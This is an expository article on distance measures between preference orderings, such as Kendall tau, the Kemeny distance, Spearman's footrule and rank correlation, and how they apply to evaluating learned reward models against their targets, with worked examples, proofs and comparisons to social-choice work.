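# Distances between preference orderings for evaluating learned reward and preference models

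## What is compared: orderings, reward models and targets

A distance between preference orderings is a number that measures how much two rankings of the same options differ. Statisticians and voting theorists have used these distances for decades, mostly to merge the rankings of many judges into one. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, trace the standard version of that task to work by Kemeny in 1959 and by Kemeny and Snell in 1962. Machine learning researchers have since also used such distances to evaluate reward models. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, with higher scores for better outputs, and developers train many AI systems against one. Because the reward model stands in for something nobody can write down exactly, such as what users want from an answer, evaluators want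 to know how closely it matches what it represents.

The natural way to check a reward model is to rank the same items twice, once by the model and once by its target, meaning the ordering or reward function it should match. Many sensible measures can summarize how well the two rankings agree, and they can leave very different impressions. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that must adapt to individual users, ranks the reward models themselves, first by benchmark score and then by how well each picks the best of several responses. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from -1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.26. Their NDCG, a measure from web search that gives most weight to the top of the list, was 0.92. Part of that gap comes from the measures' different scales, since a competing benchmark with a Spearman correlation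 of 0.09 still had an NDCG of 0.66.

### From pairwise preferences to scores

Most reward models for language models come from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes what happens next: the developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number for each response, and adjusts the whole thing until the numbers fit the recorded choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(i) is the score of response i, then

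P(a judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each human choice. The loss on a comparison is 1.3 if the model scores the rejected response 1 point above the chosen one, and 8.0 if it scores it 8 points above. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

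When people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this procedure recovers the true scores, up to that constant. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites extensive statistical work to that effect, and treats what makes a reward model good as a separate question. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, however, Lambert points out that real preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive, so a person may prefer i to j, j to k, and k to i. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because numerical order is transitive. The reward model therefore induces an ordering whatever the data looked like, and sorting the items by score gives that ordering.

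The target is harder to obtain. In a controlled experiment, the experimenters may write the target reward function themselves or use a gold reward model, which stands in for the unknown target, typically because it was trained on much more data. Outside such experiments, usually only human labels on a sample of pairs are available.

### Four responses and two models

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, with the target rewards below. Two reward models, M1 and M2, score the same responses.

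| Response | Target | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M1 swaps the top two responses, and M2 swaps the middle two. Which model is further from the target?

M2 looks worse because it ranks a response worth 1 above a response worth 9. If the target rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a human judge would make that mistake about once in three thousand comparisons, but would make M1's mistake of putting B above A more than a quarter of the time. However, only M2 ranks the best response first, which may be all that matters to someone who only wants that response. If only the order counts, the two models are equally wrong, since each has swapped one pair of neighbors. Serious measures support each of these answers.

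### Ties

The target in the example is a strict ordering, a ranking of all the items without ties. A weak ordering also ranks all the items but may contain ties. Romano and colleagues picture it as a row of buckets, where items in the same bucket tie and every item in an earlier bucket ranks above every item in a later one. Four items have 24 strict orderings and 75 weak ones.

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so its ordering tends to be strict. Targets are often weak orderings, which allow ties. Grading a hundred responses on a five-grade scale produces many ties, and *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* describes the same effect in databases, where sorting by a field with few distinct values leaves large groups tied. Sometimes the items really are equally good. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes requests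 such as naming a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. The labeling interface also affects whether ties are recorded. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a neutral midpoint, with the eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which forces labelers to choose a side. An indifferent labeler can therefore record a tie on the first scale but must give a nearly random preference on the second.

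### Responses, trajectories and policies

So far the items have been responses to one prompt, which is the usual case for language models and suits the training data. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the fit, so comparing scores across prompts is risky.

In robotics and games, reward arrives step by step, and the items compared are often trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The evaluator ranks them by return, the sum of their rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Policies can be ordered too. A policy is the agent or language model that the reward model helps to train or select; formally, it is a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. Policies are ordered by value, the average return each one earns. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity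 of Markov Reward*, define orderings of both trajectories and policies, and prove that some orderings of each kind cannot be produced by any reward function that depends only on the current step.

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. For example, suppose one policy always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and D the other half. Their average rewards under the target are 9 and 5. A reward model that scores A to D as 10, 2, 1 and 0 ranks the four responses correctly, but gives the policies average rewards of 2 and 5, which reverses their order. This can happen because averages depend on the size of the rewards, which a ranking of responses does not include. For this reason, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, aim to preserve the ordering of policies, and want the distance between two reward functions to be zero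 whenever they order all policies the same way.

### Accuracy, metrics and correlations

Two items form a discordant pair when the two orderings rank them in opposite orders. M1 has one discordant pair with the target, A and B. M2 also has one, B and C.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labeled pairs that a reward model orders the same way as the target. With labels on all six pairs in the example, both models score 5/6. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy of this kind the primary metric for reward models and attributes its popularity to the fact that it needs only preference labels, not the target's numbers. Malik and colleagues use a harder version, in which most questions have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest. Guessing on these questions scores 25% instead of 50%. Robotics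 researchers sometimes use accuracy because they cannot compare a model's outputs directly with the true rewards. The model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026), for example, learns to rank camera observations, not to reproduce exact reward values, so the paper reports pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau, which is the number of discordant pairs rescaled to run from -1 to 1.

Accuracy increases with agreement, whereas a distance decreases, reaching zero at perfect agreement. In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical objects, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) informally describes the triangle inequality as "detours take longer".

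*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical use for the triangle inequality. If querying the target takes a lot of time or money, an evaluator can query it a limited number of times, fit a substitute that is easier to query and within a known distance of the target, and compare all further reward models with the substitute. The error in each measured distance is then at most the distance between the substitute and the target.

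A pseudometric meets the same conditions as a metric, except that distinct objects may be at distance zero. This is usually desirable for reward functions, because some changes, such as doubling every reward, leave behavior unchanged. Euclidean distance, which is based on the differences between rewards, doesn't work here. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure, even though they order all policies identically. They also note that a tiny reward function and its negative are very close, even though they order policies in opposite ways.

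Many of the candidate distances in this field start out as correlations, so a correlation ρ has to be converted into a distance. The obvious choice is 1 − ρ, but Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, gives a short proof that it violates the triangle inequality. For example, let x and y be two uncorrelated reward functions with equal variance, and let z be their sum. Then z has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. Under 1 − ρ, the distance from x to y is 1, but the distances from x to z and from z to y add up to only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58.

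The repair is a square root:

d = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

With the square root, the direct distance is 0.71 and the detour is 0.77. The formula works because, once both variables have mean zero and length 1, it gives half the straight-line distance between them, and straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. The distance ranges from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect opposition. van Dongen and Enright show that the formula works for both Pearson and Spearman correlations. Kendall's tau does not need the root when the orderings are strict, since (1 − τ)/2 is then the share of discordant pairs. The root does not change the order of the distances, so an evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is closer to the target does not need it.

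### Using a reward model

Developers use reward models to improve a language model's behavior, and the two most common methods require different things from the reward model. One method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling dialogue, describes a typical setup in which the policy produces 16 responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

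Policy gradient methods change the policy itself by raising the probability of outputs that score above the current average. In the simplest setting Shang and colleagues analyze, the update for each output is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. An output the policy rarely produces therefore has almost no influence, whatever its score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

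Regret is the target reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the target, and it depends on which candidates are available. If the candidates are all four responses of the example, M1 selects B and has a regret of 1, while M2 selects A and has no regret. If the only candidates are B and C, M1 has no regret and M2 has a regret of 8.

A learned reward can also be evaluated without distances, by training a policy on it and measuring how well the policy performs. Gleave and colleagues list the drawbacks of this method. Training takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the reward model. A good result can also be misleading. Suppose a user ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The trained agent still goes to the best destination, so the error stays hidden until that destination is closed and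 the agent goes to the worst one.

### Where the measures part

There are five main positions on how to measure the gap between a reward model and its target.

- Count the pairs in the wrong order, as the Kendall distance does, or the Kemeny distance, which Kemeny and Snell derived from a short list of axioms and which also covers ties.
- Measure displacement, that is, how many positions each item has moved; the plain sum of these moves is Spearman's footrule.
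- Compare distributions with the earth mover's distance, the least total of mass times distance moved that turns one into the other.
- Compare the reward values themselves, after removing differences that have no effect on behavior, as the distances EPIC, DARD and STARC do to varying degrees.
- Make the measure depend on the policy, because, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove, a reward model that works well for one language model can make training very slow for another.

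One difference between the measures is how they treat ties. Suppose the target ranks two items equally and the reward model ranks one above the other. The Kemeny distance counts this half as much as a reversal. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses a version of the Kendall distance in which the penalty is an adjustable parameter, and sets it to one half. The definition of accuracy that Razin and colleagues use counts it as a full error.

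The measures also differ in how they weight mistakes. A plain count of misordered pairs cannot distinguish M1 from M2. Any measure that distinguishes them must use other information, such as the position of the mistake in the list, the gap in target reward, or the probability that the policy produces the responses involved. These considerations can favor different models, as they do in the example.

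The hardest disagreement is about what happens when a policy is optimized against the reward model. A test-set score covers only the outputs in that set, and Skalse and colleagues object that optimizing the reward shifts the policy toward different outputs, where the score may no longer hold. They want a distance that bounds regret under any amount of optimization. Lambert is similarly wary of benchmark accuracy and calls it "a proxy for a proxy". Shang and colleagues question the more basic assumption that every departure from the target does harm. They prove that under policy gradient some errors make the target reward rise faster, such as a low score for a mediocre response on which the policy would otherwise get stuck. If such errors are common in practice, the reward model closest to the target will not always be the best one to train on.

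## Counting pairs in the wrong order: Kendall tau and the Kemeny distance

The Kendall distance between two strict orderings is the number of item pairs they rank in opposite order (discordant pairs). Maurice Kendall published it in 1938, though Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use to Cramer in 1750. It is the simplest of the candidate measures, and evaluators of reward models use it more than any other, in the form of pairwise accuracy.

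In the four-response example, M1 (which swaps A and B) and M2 (which swaps B and C) are both at distance 1 from the target. The maximum distance for four items is 6, which a model reaches by reversing the whole list.

### Swaps, tau and accuracy

The Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ordering into the other. Suppose a third reward model, M3, ranks the responses C, A, D, B. It has three discordant pairs (C and A, C and B, D and B), and three swaps restore the target order:

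C A D B → A C D B → A C B D → A B C D

Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, sketch why the minimum number of neighbor swaps needed to turn one ranking into another equals the number of discordant pairs. Swapping two neighbors changes the order of only that pair, so each swap removes at most one discordant pair, and there must be at least as many swaps as discordant pairs. That many swaps is also enough, because a list that is not yet in the target order always contains two neighbors in the wrong order, and swapping them removes a discordant pair.

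Checking every pair is practical for a handful of responses, but 10,000 trajectories form about 50 million pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, can count the discordant pairs much faster. The items are numbered by their place in the target order and listed in the reward model's order, so M3 becomes 3, 1, 4, 2. The algorithm splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers in front. Each number taken from the right half forms a discordant pair with every number still left in the left half, so the algorithm adds that many pairs to the count. For M3, sorting the halves 3, 1 and 4, 2 finds one discordant pair in each, and merging 1, 3 with 2, 4 finds the third when 2 is taken before 3. For n items, the procedure takes roughly n log₂ n steps, or about 130,000 for the 10,000 trajectories.

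Kendall's tau puts the distance on a scale that does not depend on the number of items. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Since n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a Kendall distance of K gives

τ = 1 − 4K / (n(n − 1))

M1 and M2 have a tau of 0.67, M3 has a tau of 0, and a complete reversal has a tau of −1. Pairwise accuracy is the first of these two shares, so when there are no ties and the labels cover every pair,

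accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2

A benchmark that reports pairwise accuracy is therefore using the Kendall distance, with an accuracy of 75% equivalent to a tau of 0.5.

The relation between accuracy and distance still depends on how the benchmark collects its pairs. Many preference datasets have one labeled pair per prompt, so the distance for each prompt is 0 or 1, and accuracy is 1 minus the average distance. With longer rankings, pooling all the pairs gives more weight to prompts with more responses, since ten ranked responses form 45 pairs and four form only 6. If the dataset's builders kept only pairs with a clear winner, accuracy on those pairs will probably overstate the agreement on all pairs.

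### Kemeny's axioms

Kemeny gave a more principled reason to count pairs than convenience. In 1959 Kemeny listed properties that any sensible distance between rankings should have, and stated that only one distance has them all. The proof followed in a 1962 book with Snell. The axioms, which Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, also set out, are these:

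1. The distance is a metric.
2. Renaming the items, in the same way in both orderings, leaves the distance unchanged.
3. If an ordering y lies between x and z, the distances add up: d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z).
4. If two orderings agree except within a segment, meaning a block of consecutive items, the distance is what it would be if those were the only items.
5. The smallest positive distance is 1.

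In the third axiom, a strict ordering y lies between x and z if, on every pair of items, y agrees with at least one of them. The target in the example lies between M1 and M2, because it agrees with M2 about A and B, with M1 about B and C, and with both about every other pair. The axiom therefore requires the distance between M1 and M2 to equal the sum of their distances to the target, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The triangle inequality, which every metric satisfies, only requires that distance to be at most 2.

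Dropping the fourth axiom changes nothing, though someone who thinks M1's mistake is worse than M2's, or the reverse, might want to drop it because it seems to make the two equally wrong. M1 differs from the target only in the segment A, B, and M2 only in the segment B, C. By the fourth axiom, an evaluator can ignore the other items and compare a list of two items with its reverse in both cases. By the second, the names of the two items don't matter.

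### The uniqueness proof

For strict orderings, the proof in Can and Storcken's paper takes only a few steps and never uses the fourth axiom.

If two orderings differ only by a swap of neighbors, in positions k and k + 1, the distance between them can't depend on which items are swapped. This follows from the second axiom, because renaming the items turns any such pair of orderings into any other with the same k. The distance can still depend on the position, so we call it c₁ for a swap at the top of the list, c₂ for a swap one place lower, and so on. In the example, M1's distance from the target is c₁ and M2's is c₂.

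Next, take three items and reverse them. Two routes lead from A B C to C B A:

- A B C → B A C → B C A → C B A
- A B C → A C B → C A B → C B A

On both routes, each step reverses one pair and no later step changes it back. Every ordering along the way therefore lies between the two ends, and the third axiom makes the steps of each route add up to the same total, the distance from A B C to C B A. The first route swaps at the top, then at the bottom, then at the top again. The second swaps at the bottom, the top and the bottom. Hence

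c₁ + c₂ + c₁ = c₂ + c₁ + c₂

and so c₁ = c₂. Repeating the argument one place further down gives c₂ = c₃, and so on to the end of the list. Every swap of neighbors has the same cost, c.

A shortest sequence of swaps between any two orderings never reverses the same pair twice, since leaving out both swaps would make it shorter. So every ordering in the sequence again lies between the two ends, and the distance is c times the number of swaps, which equals the number of discordant pairs. The fifth axiom sets c to 1.

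The Kendall distance satisfies the axioms, and only the third needs an argument. If y lies between x and z, then y agrees with both on each pair where they agree, and disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair where they disagree. So the number of pairs on which x and y disagree, plus the number on which y and z disagree, equals the number on which x and z disagree.

Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) prove the same redundancy for strict orderings in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*. In their 2012 paper with Touri, they had called it "a rather surprising fact" and conjectured that it also holds for orderings with ties, which Can and Storcken proved.

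Their extension to ties is easiest to see with two items. A tie lies between "A above B" and "B above A", so its distances from the two must add up to a full reversal. Swapping the names A and B turns one distance into the other, so each is half a reversal. For longer lists, Can and Storcken break all the ties in two opposite ways, which puts the weak ordering midway between two strict ones whose distance they already know. The result is the Kemeny distance. Kemeny's own scale sets the smallest positive distance, which is between a tie and a strict preference, to 1. A pair tied in only one of the two orderings therefore counts 1, and a reversed pair counts 2. M1 and M2 would still be equally far from the target, both at distance 2.

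In the journal version of the paper, Can and Storcken (2018) conclude that the Kemeny distance is "much less demanding than it seems", since it follows from four conditions instead of five. They show that none of the four is redundant by giving, for each one, a function that violates only that condition. The function for the renaming axiom counts pairs as usual but gives double weight to every pair that includes one chosen item. The function for betweenness makes the distance 1 whenever two orderings differ.

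### Noisy judges

A separate argument for counting pairs comes from statistics. Suppose that there is a true ranking, and that a judge compares every pair of items. The judge gets each comparison right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and mistakes on different pairs are independent. Condorcet proposed this model in 1785. Now consider a candidate for the true ranking that disagrees with the judge on K of the N pairs. If the candidate is correct, the probability of the judge's answers is

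p^(N − K) × (1 − p)^K = p^N × ((1 − p) / p)^K

The first factor on the right is the same for all candidates, so only the number of discordant pairs matters. If p is 0.75, each additional discordant pair makes the judge's answers a third as probable. With several independent judges, the probabilities multiply, so the exponents add. Grossi (2021) uses this in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* to prove that the most likely true ranking is the one with the smallest total Kendall distance to the judges' answers.

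The Kemeny rule chooses that ranking. It is hard to apply to many items because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly. Amodio and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. An evaluator of reward models does not need to search all possible rankings, because the only candidates are the rankings given by the models under test. If labelers make mistakes in the way Condorcet supposed, the model with the highest pairwise accuracy also has the ranking most likely to be correct.

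In Condorcet's model, a judge's independent answers may not form a ranking. Six comparisons among four items have 64 possible sets of answers, of which only 24 are rankings, and the rest contain cycles. Grossi defends allowing cycles, arguing that a judge's best guesses about a ranking may well be intransitive. The usual alternative is the Mallows model, from 1957, in which judges always report a ranking. A ranking's probability falls by a constant factor with each pair on which it disagrees with the true ranking. Condorcet's model becomes the Mallows model if judges discard any set of answers that contains a cycle and start again. The most likely true ranking is still the one with the smallest total distance to the reported rankings.

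The weak point of both models is their assumption that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how far apart two items are in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, a larger gap in reward makes a mistake less likely.

M1 and M2 are equally accurate when measured against the target order itself. But if a Bradley-Terry judge with the target's rewards labels each of the six pairs once, the target's own order would match 91% of the labels on average, M1's would match 83%, and M2's only 74%. The judge agrees with M1 about A and B fairly often, but almost never agrees with M2 about B and C. Accuracy on raw human labels therefore penalizes large mistakes more than small ones, even though the Kendall distance to the true ordering doesn't. If a benchmark collects many labels for each pair and keeps the majority label, the labels converge to the target order and M1 and M2 become equally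 accurate again.

### The default in social choice

Researchers in social choice, the study of voting and collective decisions, still use this distance to compare rankings. In the recent paper *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether a rule that merges voters' rankings into one can be strategyproof, meaning that no voter can get a better result by lying. To define a better result, Lederer assumes that voters prefer whichever ranking has the smaller Kemeny distance from their own. A voter whose true ranking is a, b, c would therefore prefer b, a, c, which has one discordant pair, to c, a, b, which has two.

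Lederer's main result is that no strategyproof rule can treat all voters alike and respect every unanimous preference between two alternatives. This holds when there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. Lederer found the core of the proof with a computer search and verified the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle.

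Lederer gives two reasons for choosing the Kemeny distance. First, people already commonly minimize the total Kemeny distance, implicitly assuming that voters want a result close to their own ranking. Second, theorists understand the distance well and have characterized it repeatedly. These are good reasons to adopt it as a shared convention, but they are not evidence that voters weigh all pairs equally.

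The choice also affects the result. Lederer cites 2014 work by Bossert and Sprumont that uses betweenness without counting pairs. They count a lie as successful only if the new result lies between the voter's true ranking and the result of an honest vote. By that standard, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof for any number of alternatives. Betweenness alone cannot compare some pairs of rankings, and the impossibility appears once the Kemeny distance ranks those as well.

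### Should every swap cost the same?

Farnoud and Milenkovic think that for many purposes a distance should not count all swaps of neighbors equally. Their example is the Economist Intelligence Unit's list of the world's ten best cities to live in, which ranks Melbourne first, Vienna second, Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna changes the winner, while swapping Toronto and Calgary is hard to notice, yet each swap gives a Kendall distance of 1. They make the same point about search results, where the difference in clicks between first and second place is much larger than between neighbors further down.

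Dropping the segment axiom does not help, as the proof shows. Farnoud and colleagues trace the equal costs to betweenness, and replace that axiom with a weaker one to get distances that give more weight to the top of the list. But betweenness forces equal costs only in combination with the renaming axiom. Suppose that costs depend on the items, so that reversing B and C costs 8 and reversing A and B costs 1. Both routes from A B C to C B A reverse the same three pairs, so their totals still match and betweenness holds, but the renaming axiom fails. If costs depend on position instead, the renaming axiom holds and betweenness fails. An evaluator who wants to distinguish M1 from M2 therefore has to give up either betweenness or renaming, depending on the reason for treating the two mistakes differently.

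The model of choice in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* (Baldiga and Green, 2010) shows what betweenness assumes, though the condition sounds purely geometric. In the model, someone uses a ranking to pick the best option from a menu drawn at random. The distance between two rankings is the probability that they lead to different picks. If every menu is a pair and all pairs are equally likely, this probability is the share of discordant pairs, which is again the Kendall distance.

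Betweenness can fail when menus contain more than two items. Suppose there are three items, and the menu contains all three with probability q and is otherwise a random pair. A B C and C B A give different choices from every menu, so the distance between them is 1. The route through A C B and C A B also has length 1. The route through B A C and B C A has length 1 + q, because the choice from the full menu changes twice, from A to B and then from B to C. All the orderings on this route count as lying between the two ends, so the third axiom requires its length to be 1 as well, which is true only if q is zero.

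For a reward model, the answer depends on how the model is used. A developer who has the model label pairs of responses as better or worse is using menus of two, and if all pairs are equally likely, the Kendall distance is exactly the error rate. In best-of-n, some swaps change the user's answer far more often than others, but the Kendall distance counts them equally. Suppose that a user's 16 candidates are a random selection from a pool of 100 responses. Swapping the top two responses in the pool changes the user's answer whenever both are among the 16, which happens about 2.4% of the time. Swapping the 50th and 51st changes it only if both are among the 16 and none of the 49 better responses is, which is nearly 50,000 times less likely by Baldiga and Green's formula.

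The four-way questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark are a step toward larger menus. In the example, if all 11 menus of two or more responses are equally likely, M1 picks differently from the target on four of them and M2 on two. If all four responses are always available, M1's distance from the target is 1 and M2's is 0.

The case for the renaming axiom depends on what the evaluator knows. Voters in an election submit only rankings, and it would be unfair to give some candidates more weight than others. An evaluator who has only preference labels is in a similar position, with no evidence that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. But an evaluator with a gold reward model or a hand-written target knows that putting C above B loses 8 points of reward and putting B above A loses 1, and fairness to responses is no reason to ignore that difference. Baldiga and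 Green treat all alternatives alike in most of their paper, but they hold that disagreement about alternatives known to be unavailable, or less likely to be available than others, should not affect the distance. A response that the policy almost never produces is much like such an alternative.

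## Measuring how far items move: Spearman's footrule and rank correlation

The Kendall distance compares items two at a time, while Spearman's footrule and rank correlation are based on how many positions each item has moved. The footrule, written F, is the sum of these moves over all items. The rank correlation, written ρ (rho), is calculated from the sum of their squares. Both are named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, who wrote about correlation in the early 1900s.

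M3, for example, ranks the four responses C, A, D, B. Compared with the target order A, B, C, D, the items have moved 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, so F is 6 and the sum of squares, S, is 10. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation (the covariance divided by both standard deviations) between two lists of positions. Each list contains the numbers 1 to n, so both have the same variance v, equal to (n² − 1)/12. If c is their covariance, expanding the squares in S gives S = 2n(v − c), and solving for c/v, which is ρ, gives the formula. For four items, ρ is 1 − S/10, so M3, with S = 10, has a ρ of 0.

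Like Kendall's tau, rho runs from −1 to 1. The footrule runs from 0 to n²/2, or (n² − 1)/2 if n is odd, and its average over all orderings is (n² − 1)/3, as *How permutations displace points and stretch intervals* (2015) shows. A random ordering therefore averages about two thirds of the maximum footrule but half the maximum Kendall distance, so chance level for a footrule divided by its maximum is about 0.67 rather than 0.5.

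Many orderings other than the reversal reach the maximum footrule distance F. If a reward model swaps the top 50 of 100 responses with the bottom 50 and keeps the order within each half, F is 5,000, the largest possible value, but 49.5% of the pairs are in the right order.

### Long moves and short ones

One badly misplaced item is a different kind of error from many small slips, which is a reason to measure how far items move. Suppose one reward model ranks 100 responses correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Another puts the worst one last but reverses the order within each consecutive group of three among the top 99. Both rankings have 99 discordant pairs out of 4,950, so both models have a pairwise accuracy of 98%.

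| Error | K | F | S | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response moved to the top | 99 | 198 | 9,900 | 0.94 |
| 33 groups of three reversed | 99 | 132 | 264 | 0.998 |

A user who is given the top-ranked response gets the worst of the hundred from one model and the third best from the other. The footrule is 50% larger for the model with the serious error, and S is nearly 40 times as large. But that model's ρ of 0.94 still looks excellent on the usual scale, so an evaluator who saw only ρ would have no reason to worry.

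### Where the measures disagree

Long and short moves can also put the measures in conflict. The table compares four orderings with the target A B C D.

| Ordering | K | F | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D (M1) | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A C B D (M2) | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| D B C A | 5 | 6 | −0.8 |
| C D A B | 4 | 8 | −0.6 |

C D A B is closer to the target than D B C A by the Kendall distance and by rho, but further away by the footrule.

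This happens because moves in opposite directions cancel. An item goes down one place for each item that overtakes it and up one place for each item it overtakes. In D B C A, D overtakes B and C, which both overtake A, so B and C stay where they were. They appear in four of the five discordant pairs but add nothing to the footrule. In C D A B, no item both overtakes and is overtaken, so nothing cancels. Rho agrees with the Kendall distance here because S squares each move, which gives large moves more weight. The two moves of 3 in D B C A add 18 to S, while the four moves of 2 in C D A B add 16.

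Rho can also be written in terms of pairs, because S is twice the sum, over all discordant pairs, of the number of positions between the two items in the target. Putting D above A therefore counts three times as much as putting D above C. If the target rewards were evenly spaced, rho would measure the total reward gap across all misordered pairs, which is a sensible way to evaluate a reward model.

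The rewards in the running example, 10, 9, 1 and 0, are unevenly spaced. The reward gaps across the misordered pairs add up to 30 for D B C A and 36 for C D A B, so by that total the footrule ranks the two orderings correctly and rho doesn't. This is luck, since the footrule uses no more information about rewards than rho does. M1 and M2 tie on all three measures because each swaps only two neighbors. Weighted versions of the footrule can separate them, if the evaluator has a reason for the weights.

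### Within a factor of two

The footrule and the Kendall distance can't drift arbitrarily far apart. Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that

K + T ≤ F ≤ 2K

where T is the least number of swaps, of any two items and not just neighbors, that turns one ordering into the other. D B C A needs one such swap and meets the lower bound exactly (5 + 1 = 6). C D A B meets the upper bound (8 = 2 × 4).

The upper bound follows from the rule about overtaking. An item's move is the difference between the number of items that overtake it and the number it overtakes, so it can't exceed the number of discordant pairs that include the item. Summing over all items counts each discordant pair twice, once for each member, which gives F ≤ 2K.

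The lower bound is easier to see when the footrule is also expressed in terms of swaps. Suppose any two items can be swapped, and each swap has a weight equal to the difference between their positions, so that swapping neighbors has weight 1. According to *The generating function for total displacement* (2014), the smallest total weight needed to turn one ordering into the other is exactly half the footrule. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, illustrate this with the reversal of A B C D, which takes six swaps of neighbors. Swapping A and D directly has weight 3 and swapping B and C has weight 1, for a total of 4, which is half the footrule of 8.

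Swapping two items k positions apart changes their order, and possibly the order of each relative to the k − 1 items between them, so it adds at most 2k − 1 discordant pairs. For the sequence of swaps that turns one ranking into the other with the smallest sum of k, K is therefore at most twice that sum minus the number of swaps. Twice the sum is F, and the number of swaps is at least T, so K ≤ F − T.

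The inequality guarantees that if one reward model is more than twice as far from the target as another by either measure, it is also further by the other measure. When the difference is smaller, the two measures can disagree, and evaluators of competitive models usually face these smaller differences. Suppose one model ranks 100 responses correctly except that it swaps two neighboring blocks of 22, and another ranks them correctly except that it reverses a block of 39. Their pairwise accuracies are 90% and 85%, but their footrules are 968 and 760, so the more accurate model is further from the target by the footrule. Rho agrees with the footrule, at 0.87 for the first model and 0.88 for the second.

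The footrule constrains rho much less. Ansari and Rockel (2026), in *The exact Spearman rho–footrule region via optimal transport*, found the highest value that rho can take for a given footrule, which completed the description of its range. If the items in a long list move by a sixth of its length on average, their formulas allow any rho from 0.09 to 0.83. Rho is 0.83 when every item moves equally far, and 0.09 when the top 9% and the bottom 9% trade places in mirror order and the other items don't move. The footrule alone can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to anyone using the reward model to pick the best response.

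### Merging several rankings

Evaluators often have to build the target ranking by merging the rankings of several labelers. This is easier to compute with the footrule than with Kendall distance. The Kemeny rule, which minimizes the total Kendall distance, is NP-hard. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* (Cook and Seiford, 1978) showed that minimizing the total footrule is an assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it in roughly n³ steps for n responses.

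The footrule allows this because the penalty for putting an item in a position depends only on where the labelers put that item. In a count of discordant pairs, the penalty for putting A third also depends on which items are above it.

*A Comparison of Some Distance-Based Choice Rules in Ranking Environments* (Nurmi, 2004) gives an example that shows how the method works and what can go wrong. Eleven voters rank the options A, B and C. Five rank them A B C, three rank them B C A, and three rank them C B A. Each cell below is the total distance between that position and the positions the voters gave the option.

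| Option | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| C | 13 | 8 | 9 |

The assignment with the smallest total displacement is A B C, at 12 + 3 + 9 = 24, so A comes first even though six of the eleven voters rank it last. Voters are so divided on A that its displacement is about the same in every position, while moving B out of second place increases B's displacement by at least 5. The Kemeny rule gives B C A.

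Minimizing the total of squared moves gives a third answer, B A C. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) notes that this method is the Borda count, which sorts the options by average position. It is the easiest of the three methods to compute.

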